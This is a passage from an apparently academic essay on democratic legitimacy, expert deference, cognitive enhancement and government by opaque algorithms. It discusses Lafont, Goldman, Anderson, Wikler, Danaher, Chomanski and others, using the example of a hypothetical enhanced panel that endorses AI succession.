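Other defenders of binding assemblies deny that the members become an elite. They argue that anyone could have been picked, and that members soon return to ordinary life under the rules they made. They add that members could be required to explain themselves to the public, as randomly chosen magistrates in ancient Athens were when they left office. Lafont (2020) is not reassured, and points out in a second set of replies, *A militant defence of democracy*, that the evidence of members' responsible behavior comes mostly from assemblies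 that only gave advice. Lafont's concern is that people might behave differently if they had real power and could not be voted out.

Her critics also accuse her of a double standard, because she defends constitutional courts, which make binding decisions without being elected. She answers that courts give the losing side specific reasons it can use to challenge the decision later, and that citizens can reopen a debate in court without first winning a majority. The accusation still has some force, because an assembly could do much the same if it published its reasons and had to reconsider them when challenged. The enhanced panel could not offer this protection, because outsiders cannot follow its published reasons well enough to challenge them.

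### How a novice can choose between experts

Lafont accepts that citizens must rely on experts for facts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, epidemiologists and economists could estimate how many deaths and job losses a policy would cause, but she thinks citizens had to decide which losses were worth accepting. This division of labor works only if citizens can recognize good experts.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject herself can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

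An expert's argument usually depends on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot check. The novice therefore has little chance of getting what he calls direct justification, which means seeing for herself that the premises are true and support the conclusion. But she may get indirect justification from watching two experts argue. If one answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, she can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that she should treat this evidence with care, since a practiced debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than he is.

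Counting experts is also risky. A guru's thousand followers add little to the guru's word if they believe whatever he tells them, and a rumor does not become more credible because a fourth person repeats it. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that relying on the number of experts is often a bad idea, but he disputes the general principle that opinions which depend on someone else's add no evidence. For example, people who copy an expert may have shown good judgment in choosing whom to copy. Academic degrees and professional licenses are third-party appraisals, but Goldman points out that they too rest on agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept.

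A novice can learn more from experts' track records, because a statement that she cannot check today may become easy to check later. She cannot calculate when the next solar eclipse will occur, but she can go outside on the predicted day and look.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turns this kind of evidence into a procedure that someone with a high-school education and an internet connection can follow. She judges expertise by ranking people on a scale from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers whose colleagues build on their findings. To judge honesty, she looks for conflicts of interest, faked data, selective quotation and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.

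Her third criterion is responsibility, which means answering to other inquirers. One sign that someone lacks it is what she calls dialogic irrationality. Suppose someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils, a paleontologist lists a series of them leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the critic repeats that there are none. A layperson who knows nothing about fossils can see that the critic has not answered the paleontologist. The layperson could not have faulted him on this ground if he had replied, wrongly, that two of the animals were reptiles.

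Finally, she asks whether the trustworthy experts agree, and says laypeople should suspend judgment if they do not. On climate change, Anderson found that the first results of a simple web search led to a survey of scientific papers in which 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. She concludes that ordinary people can judge whom to believe on technical questions, so relying on science need not make a policy undemocratic. Many Americans nevertheless doubted the consensus, which Anderson blames on irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings are inconvenient for their values.

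### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once a novice has found a reliable authority, she has to decide what to do with her own view. On Raz's service conception of authority, she should obey if she would follow the reasons she already has more closely by obeying than by deciding for herself. The authority's directive then replaces those reasons in her deliberation, which Raz calls pre-emption. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator gain nothing if they reopen it whenever one of them dislikes the ruling.

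This idea has to answer Estlund's charge of an expert/boss fallacy when it is used to explain who may give orders. Linda Zagzebski extends it to belief, where nobody is giving orders. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) traces the idea's appeal to an argument from track records: if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its verdict can only make you less accurate.

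Suppose, for example, that an authority is right on 95 percent of yes-or-no questions, you are right on 70 percent, and your errors are independent of the authority's. You will disagree on 32 percent of questions, and the authority will be right in about 89 percent of those disagreements. If you follow your own view in a random quarter of them, your accuracy will be just under 89 percent, compared with 95 percent if you always defer.

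Lange prefers the total evidence view, on which an authority's word is a weighty reason that people should add to their own. He thinks replacing their reasons with its word is especially dangerous when the authority is an AI. Users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. The system may also influence what they read, so that they never see the evidence against it. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favor of an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to examine.

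Lange says people should defer to a reliable system unless the question lies outside the system's proven field, the system shows bias or recurring errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the system probably did not take into account.

The two views often lead to the same answer. In the example above, someone who combined both opinions correctly would still believe the authority every time, with about 98 percent confidence when the opinions agreed and 89 percent when they did not. The views differ more when she knows something specific. If a patient's medical record lists a drug she never took, she should not let a diagnosis based on that record replace what she knows.

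Lange's first exception matters most for the enhanced panel, because no test of its members' abilities covered whether a future without humans would be good.

### Deferring on moral questions

Few people would find it odd to believe that a mushroom is poisonous only because a biologist says so. Believing that eating meat is wrong only because a friend with good judgment says so seems stranger, and philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with forming moral beliefs this way.

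Lafont offers one argument against it in her reply to Goodin. Goodin suggests that some citizens may care above all that society's decisions be correct, and could regard a majority's decision as their own because it is likely to be correct. Lafont thinks this is impossible. Suppose the majority decides that editing the genes of human embryos is permissible. The reason might be that it is harmless, that its benefits outweigh its risks, or that utilitarianism is true, meaning the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Each reason would require different changes to a person's other beliefs, such as her view of when human life begins. If she knows only the verdict, she cannot tell which other beliefs she should adopt or give up. Lafont concludes that she can obey the decision blindly but cannot make it her own.

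Lafont's argument seems to prove less than she wants. Someone who accepts a theorem on a mathematician's word also has little idea what follows from it, and most people hold many scientific beliefs in this way. People who defer may not understand what they believe, but it does not follow that their beliefs are unreasonable.

The case for moral deference is strongest when a mistake would harm someone else. A judge might know that she tends to be too harsh with young men, and have a colleague whose sentences she has come to regard as fairer than her own. If she insisted on deciding each sentence alone, the defendants would suffer for her mistakes. She would readily defer to the colleague on a disputed fact that affected the sentence, and it is not obvious why she should trust herself more about what the sentence ought to be.

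But she has to know that the colleague is fairer. Moral judgments can't be checked against what happens the next day, as weather forecasts can. People mostly judge moral advisers by whether the rest of their moral views seem sound. This works tolerably well between two judges who already agree about most cases. It gives a voter much less reason to trust an adviser whose conclusion conflicts with what nearly everyone believes, which is when the voter would most need such a reason. Anderson trusts laypeople to follow a scientific consensus, but adds that scientists have no special expertise on the value judgments in applied science.

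Moral deference also makes it hard for a voter to justify her vote to the people it affects. Suppose she votes for AI succession because she trusts the panel, and a neighbor who does not want his grandchildren to live under AI rule asks her why. She can only refer him to the panel. Her trust may be reasonable, but on Lafont's account she has not given him the justification she owes him. The result could therefore lack legitimacy even if every voter's deference were reasonable.

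### Goldman's tests applied to the enhanced panel

Goldman designed his tests for choosing between rival experts. The voters in the referendum have thirty experts who all agree, and no rivals of similar ability, but they can still use the tests to decide how much to trust the panel.

Voters can learn something from the panel's arguments even though they cannot follow the steps that decide the question. They could watch unenhanced philosophers raise objections in public and see whether the panel answers them. If the panel ignored an objection and repeated its claim, it would be dialogically irrational by Anderson's test. If it answered every objection immediately, voters would learn only that it argues better than the philosophers, which they already knew. The panel might have defended the opposite conclusion equally well, and experiments on persuasion can help measure that danger.

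Appraisals by third parties help even less. Unenhanced examiners can certify the members' skill only at tasks whose answers the examiners can check, and AI succession is not one of them. Other enhanced people could vouch for the panel, but voters would then need someone to vouch for those people. Perhaps people could form a chain in which each assesses someone slightly more enhanced, but an early mistake could mislead everyone further along.

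The panel has no track record on succession, but a good forecasting record would still be a reason to believe its factual predictions, at least where outsiders can tell whether its earlier forecasts came true. That becomes harder as the gap in ability grows. A good forecasting record would give voters almost no reason to accept the panel's judgment that the future it predicts is better than the alternatives.

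Voters can learn more from the members' interests and biases, because they can investigate these without understanding the argument. They can find out who paid for the enhancements, whether the members own shares in AI companies, and whether any members are emulated minds who might take part in the future they recommend. A serious conflict of interest would be a good reason to distrust the panel, but finding none would reassure voters only a little, since the enhancements themselves may have given all the members a preference that no financial record would reveal.

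The value of the panel's unanimity depends on how its members reached agreement. Suppose that each member, working alone, would be right 60 percent of the time on questions like this one, and that yes and no seemed equally likely beforehand. If all thirty independently answered yes, the odds that they were right would be more than 190,000 to 1. If one member worked out the answer and the other twenty-nine copied it, the odds would be only 3 to 2. The actual panel's members had the same treatment and worked together for two years, so their unanimity is probably much weaker evidence than thirty independent answers would be. A government could make agreement more informative by appointing several panels, enhancing them by different methods and keeping them apart until they had all reported. Better planning could improve this test more than the other four.

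If the government also chose the members by lot, a voter could learn something about herself from their agreement. When thirty randomly chosen people have separately reached the same answer, Laplace's standard rule of thumb puts the chance that the next person would reach it too at 31 in 32, or about 97 percent. The voter would then have good reason to think she would vote yes if enhanced, so her deference would no longer seem blind by Lafont's definition. But Lafont asks whether a decision fits the citizen's own interests and values. If enhancement would change what the voter cares about, the 97 percent is the chance that she would vote yes with values she does not hold now.

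## An enhanced majority and an unenhanced minority

Enhanced voters would have less need to take the panel on trust. Suppose that, twenty years later, eight in ten adults are enhanced and can follow the panel's argument, while the other two cannot. The unenhanced are still citizens and are as capable as most adults today, but people with much better minds now run the country to suit themselves.

### Wikler's thought experiment

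The philosopher Daniel Wikler asks what would happen to the freedom of an unenhanced minority in *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). He starts with guardianship, which most people accept. When a court finds that an adult with an intellectual disability cannot manage money or weigh up medical treatments, it may appoint a guardian to decide for her. The usual justification for this paternalism is that she lacks the competence to protect her own interests.

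Whether someone can manage depends on her surroundings as well as her mind. Wikler points out that a person who would be lost in New York may do well on a farm. An enhanced majority would probably rebuild its surroundings to match its abilities, and people of ordinary intelligence would then make ruinous mistakes. Wikler argues that the majority could restrict their liberties for the same reason that courts now restrict the liberties of people with intellectual disabilities.

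A mortgage borrower today can understand roughly what she will pay and what will happen if she stops paying. Enhanced lenders and borrowers might prefer contracts in which the payments depend on several hundred conditions, because these contracts spread risk better and cost less. Enhanced people could read such a contract in ten minutes, but an unenhanced adult who signed one would have no idea when she might lose her house. After enough such losses, a court might forbid unenhanced people to sign without a guardian, even though their minds were no worse than before.

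Anyone who finds it outrageous for an enhanced majority to place unenhanced adults under guardianship has to explain why guardianship is acceptable now for people with intellectual disabilities. Nobody has kept city life as simple as farm life for their sake, which weakens the reply that ordinary adults have a right to a society simple enough for them to run their own lives. One could also conclude that present societies owe disabled people more than they give them, such as a helper who explains a contract and leaves the decision to the person signing it.

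The spread of literacy was a similar change. Bioethicists Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, point out that learning to read changes the brain, as drugs do, and often more durably. In a medieval village, an illiterate man could run a farm as well as his neighbors. Once daily life depended on written documents, the same man would have needed help with a lease or a bank account, and Mill would have denied him the vote. But literate majorities mostly responded by teaching people to read rather than putting them under guardians. According to *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?*, advanced societies seem to require more and more cognitive ability.

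### A threshold that might move

Ordinary adults would not become incompetent merely because other people were enhanced. A driver who stays in her lane and stops at red lights is competent even if she shares the road with racing drivers. Under Estlund's competence gap proviso, ordinary adults keep their right to decide as long as they stay above the threshold for competence.

This protects ordinary adults only as long as the tasks stay the same. Wikler's argument requires only that harder tasks replace easier ones, even if no particular task becomes harder. Someone competent to sign a simple mortgage may not be competent to sign the more complex kind that replaces it.

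The unenhanced borrower would not have to lose all her freedom. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticizes the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing. It favors limited guardianship, which covers only some decisions and so gives people more freedom without removing protection they need. Under such a law, she might need a guardian for her mortgage but still choose her own doctor, religion and husband. Bromwich and Millum (2026) argue in *The Separate Grounds of Competence* that even people with marginal autonomy make decisions that others should respect, and that doing so is compatible with protecting these people from harm.

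The threshold might also rise with the stakes. Some bioethicists, including Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, hold that patients need more competence to make riskier choices. *Competence and Paternalism* (DeMarco 2002) argues against this sliding scale. If the scale is right and also applies to public decisions, ordinary adults might not be competent to decide on AI succession, but the enhanced majority might not be either.

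### A liberal reply

Classical liberals can accept that competent people may restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, and still deny that enhanced people may do this to normal adults. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do something, but he made exceptions for children and others who still need looking after. Wikler argues that ordinary adults might one day be among these exceptions.

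One of Mill's examples suggests a better answer. If a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only dangerous, the official should warn him and let him decide.

Enhanced people could give similar warnings. A borrower who cannot follow the contract can still understand that nine in ten unenhanced people who signed one like it lost their homes. If she signs anyway, she is taking a risk she knows about, as patients do when they agree to surgery. The liberal reply therefore protects ordinary adults wherever someone can describe the dangers in terms they understand, which probably includes most of private life. It is weaker where they could not understand even a summary.

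### Equal moral status and unequal rights

A deeper worry is that enhanced people would matter more morally than everyone else. Most people think it is worse to kill a human than a dog, and they often explain this by humans' greater mental capacities. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how people regard humans whose capacities are no higher than some animals'. McMahan, in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks the possibility of enhancement makes some of these problems worse. Anyone who ranks humans above dogs because of their mental capacities has to explain why enhanced people would not rank above ordinary ones.

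Buchanan argues in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that being a person requires only passing a threshold. Anyone who can respond to reasons and answer for her actions is a person, and doing this brilliantly does not make someone more of a person. People already treat geniuses and those of modest intelligence as moral equals. Buchanan doubts that anyone can say what further capacity would create a status above personhood. Even if some capacity did, ordinary people would still be persons and have the same rights as before.

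However, moral equals may have unequal rights. Sparrow (2014) reports in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that Buchanan thinks enhanced people might cooperate in ways beyond even the most intelligent people today. They would have a legitimate interest in doing so, and they might have to exclude people who could only get in the way. If such cooperation produced most of society's benefits, there would in effect be two classes of citizens, with different rights to take part in the economy and possibly in politics. A research team does no wrong to an applicant it turns away because she cannot do the mathematics, since she can work elsewhere, but a citizen excluded in this way could not easily find another country.

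The science writer Ronald Bailey is more optimistic. In The New Atlantis (2011), he says that enhancement will happen whatever people think of it, and he trusts existing institutions to protect both enhanced and unenhanced people. Liberal institutions have indeed given equal legal rights to people of very unequal ability. But the most able people have always needed the others as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and an enhanced majority might not need the unenhanced in these roles.

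### From personal liberty to political voice

Wikler's argument concerns civil liberties and does not by itself justify taking away anyone's vote. A guardian protects a person from her own mistakes, but a single vote rarely harms the person who casts it. Voters have power over other people, so the case for excluding some voters has to appeal to the interests of others, as Brennan's competence principle does.

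Someone may need help managing his money and still be able to choose between parties. The European Court of Human Rights treated these as separate questions in *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010). A Hungarian court had placed a man with manic depression under partial guardianship, and the country's constitution automatically barred him from voting as a result. The European court held that Hungary had violated his rights by disenfranchising him without considering his individual case.

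The liberal reply has a similar limit. Under it, enhanced people may not run an ordinary adult's life for her, but a vote on AI succession concerns everyone's lives, so the reply does not settle who should get to vote. Equal moral status does not settle this either, since children have full moral status but cannot vote.

Brennan's principle would extend Wikler's reasoning to the vote. If an enhanced majority redesigned law and public finance to suit itself, unenhanced voters would understand less and less of what they were voting on. The majority could then call these voters incompetent, even though they would know as much as voters do now.

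Sparrow considers a more direct threat to political equality. Supporters of moral enhancement hope that drugs, implants or genetic changes will make people behave better. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that the world urgently needs this to deal with climate change and to keep terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction. Sparrow replies that terrorists would be very unlikely to volunteer, so governments would have to treat everyone. People would still respond to different degrees, and scientists who could produce the change could presumably measure it. Everyone might then know which citizens were the most moral. Sparrow thinks these citizens would have some claim to a larger share of political power, though he does not think they would have a higher moral status.

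Several theories of democracy would support that claim. On one view, elections mainly let the public choose between competing elites and remove bad governments. A country could satisfy this view by reserving public office for the morally enhanced and letting everyone vote on which of them should govern. If democracy is valuable because majorities tend to find the right answer, morally enhanced people would presumably find it more often. Even those who value public deliberation might give extra weight to people less swayed by self-interest. Under all these arrangements, ordinary people would lose their political equality but keep their personal liberties. Wikler's case is different because they could lose control of their money while still having the vote.

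The demographic objection would be harder to make against the morally enhanced, because they should have fewer hidden prejudices. But somebody would have to certify that they were better people, and citizens disagree about what morality requires. Sparrow doubts that moral enhancement will ever work. More empathy might, for example, lead a judge to acquit a plainly guilty defendant.

Sparrow also fears that a treatment could fail without anyone noticing. Claims that someone has become more moral are hard to disprove, so people who had the treatment might go on believing they were superior, and authoritarian rulers might use such claims to justify their power while knowing they were false. An enhanced majority could make a related mistake about AI succession if it took agreement with the panel as a sign that someone's enhancement had worked, since everyone who disagreed would then seem to need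 more treatment.

### How a liberal democracy could split in two

Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a decent liberal democracy in which genetic enhancements are safe, affordable and voluntary, so neither the price of treatment nor a dictator's decision could create an enhanced elite. But many of its citizens distrust the government, large companies and scientists, as they do in several Western countries today.

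Some of these citizens show what Bognar calls knowledge resistance. They reject or avoid good evidence because they do not want to accept what follows from it, as he thinks many people did when they refused mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. The science of enhancement would be difficult, governments would regulate it closely, and a few big companies would probably sell it, so distrustful people would have many reasons to be suspicious. Many also believe that genes define human nature, or that natural things are safer than artificial ones. Politicians could exploit these feelings until whole communities rejected enhancement.

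Better-educated people would be more likely to accept enhancement. Their descendants would be healthier and more intelligent, cooperate more productively and grow richer. Families who refused would find it harder to get good jobs and university places, and over time they might form an underclass, even though they kept all their legal rights.

Bognar notes that the unenhanced could also prevail if politicians used their resentment to win power. If everyone has an equal vote, this depends on how many unenhanced voters there are and how far enhanced people agree. If 80 of 100 voters are enhanced and they split 44 to 36, the 20 unenhanced voters can decide the result, but not if all 80 vote the same way, as they might after following the same argument.

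Bognar asks what the government should do about the divide. Some egalitarians think inequality is unjust only when it comes from bad luck rather than choice, and refusing an available enhancement looks like a choice. Others care mainly about whether citizens relate to one another as equals, so they would object to the hierarchy. But the government could prevent the hierarchy only by forcing people to accept enhancement or severely limiting everyone's access to it. Limiting access would favor the refusers' view of a good life over other people's. Bognar concludes that liberal theories have trouble condemning the result without setting one liberal value against another.

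This seems to give too much weight to the idea that the refusers chose their position. After a generation, many of the unenhanced would be people whose parents had refused for them, and some genetic changes can be made only before birth. Those people's disadvantages would be a matter of luck.

### Enhancement for everyone

Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, argues that widespread epistemic enhancement would make democratic decisions more legitimate. He defines "epistemic enhancement" as any biomedical intervention intended to improve the capacities people use to gain knowledge, including moral knowledge. He thinks enhancement would increase legitimacy whether legitimacy depends on good results or on a process that respects citizens.

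By the jury theorem, enhancement could improve results if it made each voter even slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Danaher hopes that enhanced voters would also judge more independently, because they would be less open to emotional appeals and more confident in their own abilities. But if they all took the same drug and it biased them in the same direction, they would judge less independently than before.

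Enhancement could also help governments give citizens reasons they understand. Danaher borrows an example in which a government bans private schools based on long, technical reports. The government owes an explanation to parents who object, but few of them can understand the reports. Journalists and think tanks can help, but parents with better memories and fewer biases could judge more of the evidence for themselves. This is the more promising half of his case, since nothing else would enable voters to follow the enhanced panel's arguments.

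Danaher adds that enhancement may be necessary to keep experts from taking over. Experts can gain power without anyone formally granting it. Judges and jurors who cannot assess scientific evidence tend to defer to the expert who presents it, so the expert partly decides the case. If only judges were enhanced, they would become a new elite, so Danaher would extend enhancement to jurors, lawyers and litigants.

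He later objected to his own proposal when he turned from human experts to government by algorithms, arguing that modest enhancement cannot close a radical gap. A drug that slightly improves concentration might help a juror with DNA evidence, but it would do little for a voter who had to keep hundreds of connected considerations in mind. Even if the whole public eventually reached the panel's present level, its members might have improved further by then, and emulated minds could have pulled ahead by running faster.

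The objection is strongest against using enhancement to supervise experts who make new decisions every day, and weaker against using it for a single decision. The panel has already published its argument, so voters would need to reach only the level its members had when they wrote it, even if the members have advanced since. The government could postpone the referendum until enough people could follow the argument, though this might take generations.

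### People who decline enhancement

A delay would not help people who never want enhancement. Danaher denies that his proposal would coerce them. On the definition he adopts, coercion is a credible threat to make someone worse off than she is now unless she does something she would not otherwise do. He considers enhancement an offer, because people who turned it down would be no worse off than before. But a government that made enhancement a condition of voting would be threatening to take away a vote that people already had, which is coercion by the same definition. Danaher also suggests that some coercion might be acceptable, as compulsory schooling is, but democracies do not take the vote from adults who learned nothing at school.

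Refusers do not give up their say by choosing not to understand, since people who never read the news have also chosen not to understand, and they keep their votes. Bognar's argument shows at most that the government need not compensate refusers for having worse jobs. A vote gives people some protection against those who govern them, rather than compensation for doing badly in life, and refusers would need this protection more as everyone else became more capable.

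Most refusers also would not have known what they were giving up. A woman who declines a memory drug at thirty because she fears its side effects has not agreed to let other people decide without her, when she is sixty, whether AI should replace humanity. Even a clear warning might not be enough, since the Roman slave in Pettit's example knew the terms of the contract and was still in the master's power afterwards.

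Other people would be unenhanced through no choice of their own. The treatment would fail for some, as Sparrow expects of moral enhancement, and parents would have refused it on behalf of others. These people would lose their votes if the government excluded everyone who was unenhanced. To exclude only people who had refused for themselves, officials would have to investigate why each person was unenhanced.

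Excluding refusers would also bias the vote on AI succession. Many of them would have declined enhancement because they value human nature as it is, and such people are probably more likely than others to oppose replacing humanity. Suppose again that the 80 enhanced voters split 44 to 36 in favor, and that 17 of the 20 refusers are opposed. The proposal then loses by 53 votes to 47, but it would pass with 55 percent if the refusers were excluded.

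The two groups could deal with many other disagreements by separating. Bognar mentions political or geographical separation as a possible outcome if conflict between them became unmanageable, and separation might let the unenhanced live under laws they could understand. But the unenhanced could not opt out of AI succession if the new rulers controlled the whole world. To leave them a choice, the enhanced majority would have to keep part of the world under human control, even if it was certain that the panel was right.

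## Government by systems no human can follow

Governments are starting to hand decisions to computer systems, some of which nobody can fully explain. By late 2025 Albania's government had announced that an AI avatar would choose the suppliers for all its public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year. The aim is to eliminate corruption and bias, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025). If the plan works, Albanians may get better value for their taxes. But a company that loses a contract may find that no official can explain why.

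### Danaher's argument

Danaher calls this kind of government algocracy, or rule by algorithm. He means any system in which algorithms organize the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do. A tax office's software might select people for audit only when an inspector asks it to, run all day and issue court summonses that an inspector can stop, or run with nobody able to intervene. Even an inspector who can stop a summons has little basis for doing so if she cannot tell why the software issued it.

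Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He holds that legitimate procedures must let people take part in these decisions and understand them, and that this reliance makes both harder.

Danaher models his argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, because people who want good results can have the same reason to give power to software as to experts. The demand for comprehension comes from Estlund's requirement that power be justified in terms its subjects can accept. Danaher also thinks a government fails to treat citizens as moral equals if it coerces them on grounds they cannot examine.

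Algorithms are hard to understand partly because of trade secrets and machine learning. Danaher adds that programs rarely work alone. Different teams build new programs on top of old ones, and a decision may depend on interactions among many of them. Someone who spent a month mastering one program might still not know why the system flagged her neighbor for fraud.

The Amazon warehouse also shows how people can come to depend on such a system. Staff could find things for themselves when they shelved books with books, but under the new system they could find nothing without the software. Danaher borrows the writer Evgeny Morozov's phrase "invisible barbed wire" for this kind of dependence. He fears that governments will become dependent in the same way as they replace software that officials can follow with software they cannot, one sensible improvement at a time. This could happen without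 any legislature voting to give up control.

One might object that the real rulers are the programmers. Danaher answers that programmers may not understand their own systems either, and that if they did, the country would be an epistocracy of programmers.

Danaher accepts that governments have to weigh the loss of human understanding against gains in accuracy and fairness, and he does not conclude that they should ban these systems. Tax offices are often short of staff, and software can find signs of evasion in financial records that no inspector would think to compare. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can also be fairer, because it leaves less room for officials' prejudices. He suspects that some of the majority's unease about automation comes from losing officials who were biased in its favor. Danaher is more cautious about fairness, since programmers can build their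 own prejudices into software.

### Human review, monitoring and personal assistants

Danaher considers several ways to keep the software without losing participation. The most familiar is to have a human review its decisions. A European directive of 1995 gave people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based only on automated processing. The European Union has since gone further with its General Data Protection Regulation, which established what many call a right to explanation, and its AI Act of 2024, which requires companies to disclose a great deal about how their models work.

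Review fails if the reviewer cannot interpret the system. If only specialists can interpret it, judges and citizens have to take the specialists' word, which returns the country to epistocracy. Pamuk similarly concludes in *Beyond Transparency* that disclosure rules give more power to AI experts from private companies than to officials or ordinary citizens.

Other writers favor sousveillance, in which citizens watch the authorities with the same technology that the authorities use to watch them. The engineer Steve Mann argues that people who felt a public office had treated them unfairly could then support their complaint with a recording. Danaher replies that recordings do not explain decisions. A man refused disability benefit could have filmed every interview and still not know how the software scored him.

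A more ambitious idea is to give everyone an AI assistant that explains the government's systems to them. Danaher expects such assistants to help companies and governments more than individuals, because large organizations control the data. Most people would also have to trust whoever built their assistant.

Danaher mainly worries that people could work well with an assistant without understanding anything better. Computers surpassed the best human chess players in the late 1990s, but for some years afterwards teams of a human and a computer played better than either alone. Enthusiasts took these teams as a model for human work in the age of AI. Danaher points out that the teams won by deferring to the computer, and that the strongest human players were often poor partners because they overruled it too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds very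 little, which makes the example even less encouraging.

But chess teams were trying to win, whereas a citizen's assistant could be used to teach. Many players have learned a lot from chess programs that show them their mistakes. A similar assistant could help with decisions that are merely technical. When the reasoning is beyond any human, it could offer only a simplified version, leaving the citizen in the same position as the readers of the enhanced panel's twenty-page summary.

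Some philosophers hold that the tools people think with can be part of their minds. On this view, if the assistant understood a decision, the citizen using it would too. Danaher answers that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator has not consciously followed the calculation. Connecting people's minds directly to the government's systems might give them this understanding, but it is far beyond present technology, and it is unclear whether the people connected would still be separate individuals with their own say.

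Danaher's most hopeful proposal is to limit governments by law to systems that the ablest humans can follow, and to use enhancement to bring everyone else up to that level. He doubts that enhancement technology will arrive in time, or that governments and companies will give up more accurate systems while they wait.

### How transparent human officials are

Chomanski (2022) thinks Danaher's premise about comprehension is too strong. If no decision were legitimate unless citizens understood it and took an informed part in it, few decisions of any existing government would qualify. He prefers a weaker condition, under which a lack of comprehension counts against a decision's legitimacy but other considerations can outweigh it. Legitimacy then comes in degrees, and a government that wants to use an opaque system has to show that the benefits justify the loss of legitimacy.

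Chomanski imagines a city whose charter requires a public meeting before any change in the law. The council invites everyone but holds the meeting in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. A government that publishes its software's code and calls it comprehensible is doing much the same, since learning to read code takes time and money. Welfare and child-protection systems mostly affect poor families, who can least afford to learn. Other voters have little reason to make the effort, because they do not expect the software to affect them.

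Chomanski nevertheless thinks that people should often accept opaque systems. He imagines Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. She tries to be fair, but hunger and lost polo matches affect her verdicts. She starts consulting a sage, who says whether she thinks the defendant is guilty and how confident she is, but never gives reasons. Independent auditors find that the advice makes the queen more accurate. Later they find that the sage alone is more accurate than the two together, so the queen defers to the sage whenever she and the sage disagree.

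Most people would welcome the sage as an adviser, but many would hesitate to have the queen defer to her. To persuade them, Chomanski imagines that the queen had instead developed a sense of who is guilty that she could not put into words. He argues that people who would welcome that improvement should also welcome deference to a sage who makes the queen equally accurate, since the queen cannot explain her verdict in either case.

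He adds that real judges are less transparent than they seem. The psychologists Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed studies of sentencing and found that the reasons judges gave were a poor guide to what had influenced them. In one study, judges setting bail said they weighed many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. People who contrast opaque machines with judges who explain themselves are therefore idealizing the judges.

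The evidence about judges is a good reason not to hold machines to a standard that humans fail. But a judge's written reasons are useful even if they did not lead to her decision, because the defendant can show that they do not justify the sentence, and an appeal court can overturn it. If a sage gives no reasons, the appeal court has nothing to examine.

Chomanski's story also depends heavily on the auditors, who must know which verdicts were correct. They could find this out for some decisions. If software predicts that a defendant will miss his court date and the judge releases him anyway, anyone can see whether he turns up. Nobody could check the enhanced panel's judgment on AI succession this way, so it would be reasonable to accept a sage in the bail court but not in the referendum.

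Another reply to Danaher is that the problem may be smaller than he thinks. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* points out that many automated systems use simple models, such as decision trees, and that researchers have promising methods for explaining individual outputs of the complex ones. This helps with systems people cannot yet read, but not with reasoning they could not follow even if they could read it.

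### Who owes citizens an explanation

Opacity is not always objectionable. A secret ballot hides how each person voted and why, and this makes elections more legitimate. But a court is illegitimate if it convicts a man without telling him the charge, because he has a right to answer it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, uses a distinction of this kind against Danaher. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the way human rulers do. Volkov therefore thinks that the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to them, and that anyone who considers algocracy illegitimate has to find new grounds.

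*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. It argues against letting an AI process replace voting, on the grounds that language models have no moral responsibility for what they produce and so can't meaningfully be held to account.

The disagreement matters less for present systems than it seems. A hospital cannot escape its duties to a patient by blaming the scanner. Albania's government chose its avatar and still owes an explanation to the companies that lose bids. If AI systems replaced human governments altogether, there might be no human left who owed anyone an explanation. Volkov's problem would then be serious, though citizens could reasonably treat it as a reason not to create such a government.

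It is also unclear what a useful explanation would contain. One popular method is to tell people what would have changed the result, for example that the immigration office would have granted a residence permit if the applicant had had more money in the bank. Pamuk accepts that this helps people get what they want, but objects that they have to take the explanation on authority. Suppose child-protection software told parents that they could get their child back if they moved house and had psychiatric treatment. They would have little choice but to obey and no way to judge whether the advice made sense, so the explanation would give the state more power over them.

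Pamuk would rather have governments justify the system as a whole. Officials would explain in ordinary language how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for it, and citizens would judge it by standards they settled politically. A voter does not need to understand a million parameters to object that a program sends inspectors mainly to poor neighborhoods. This would give citizens something to contest, which individual explanations often don't.

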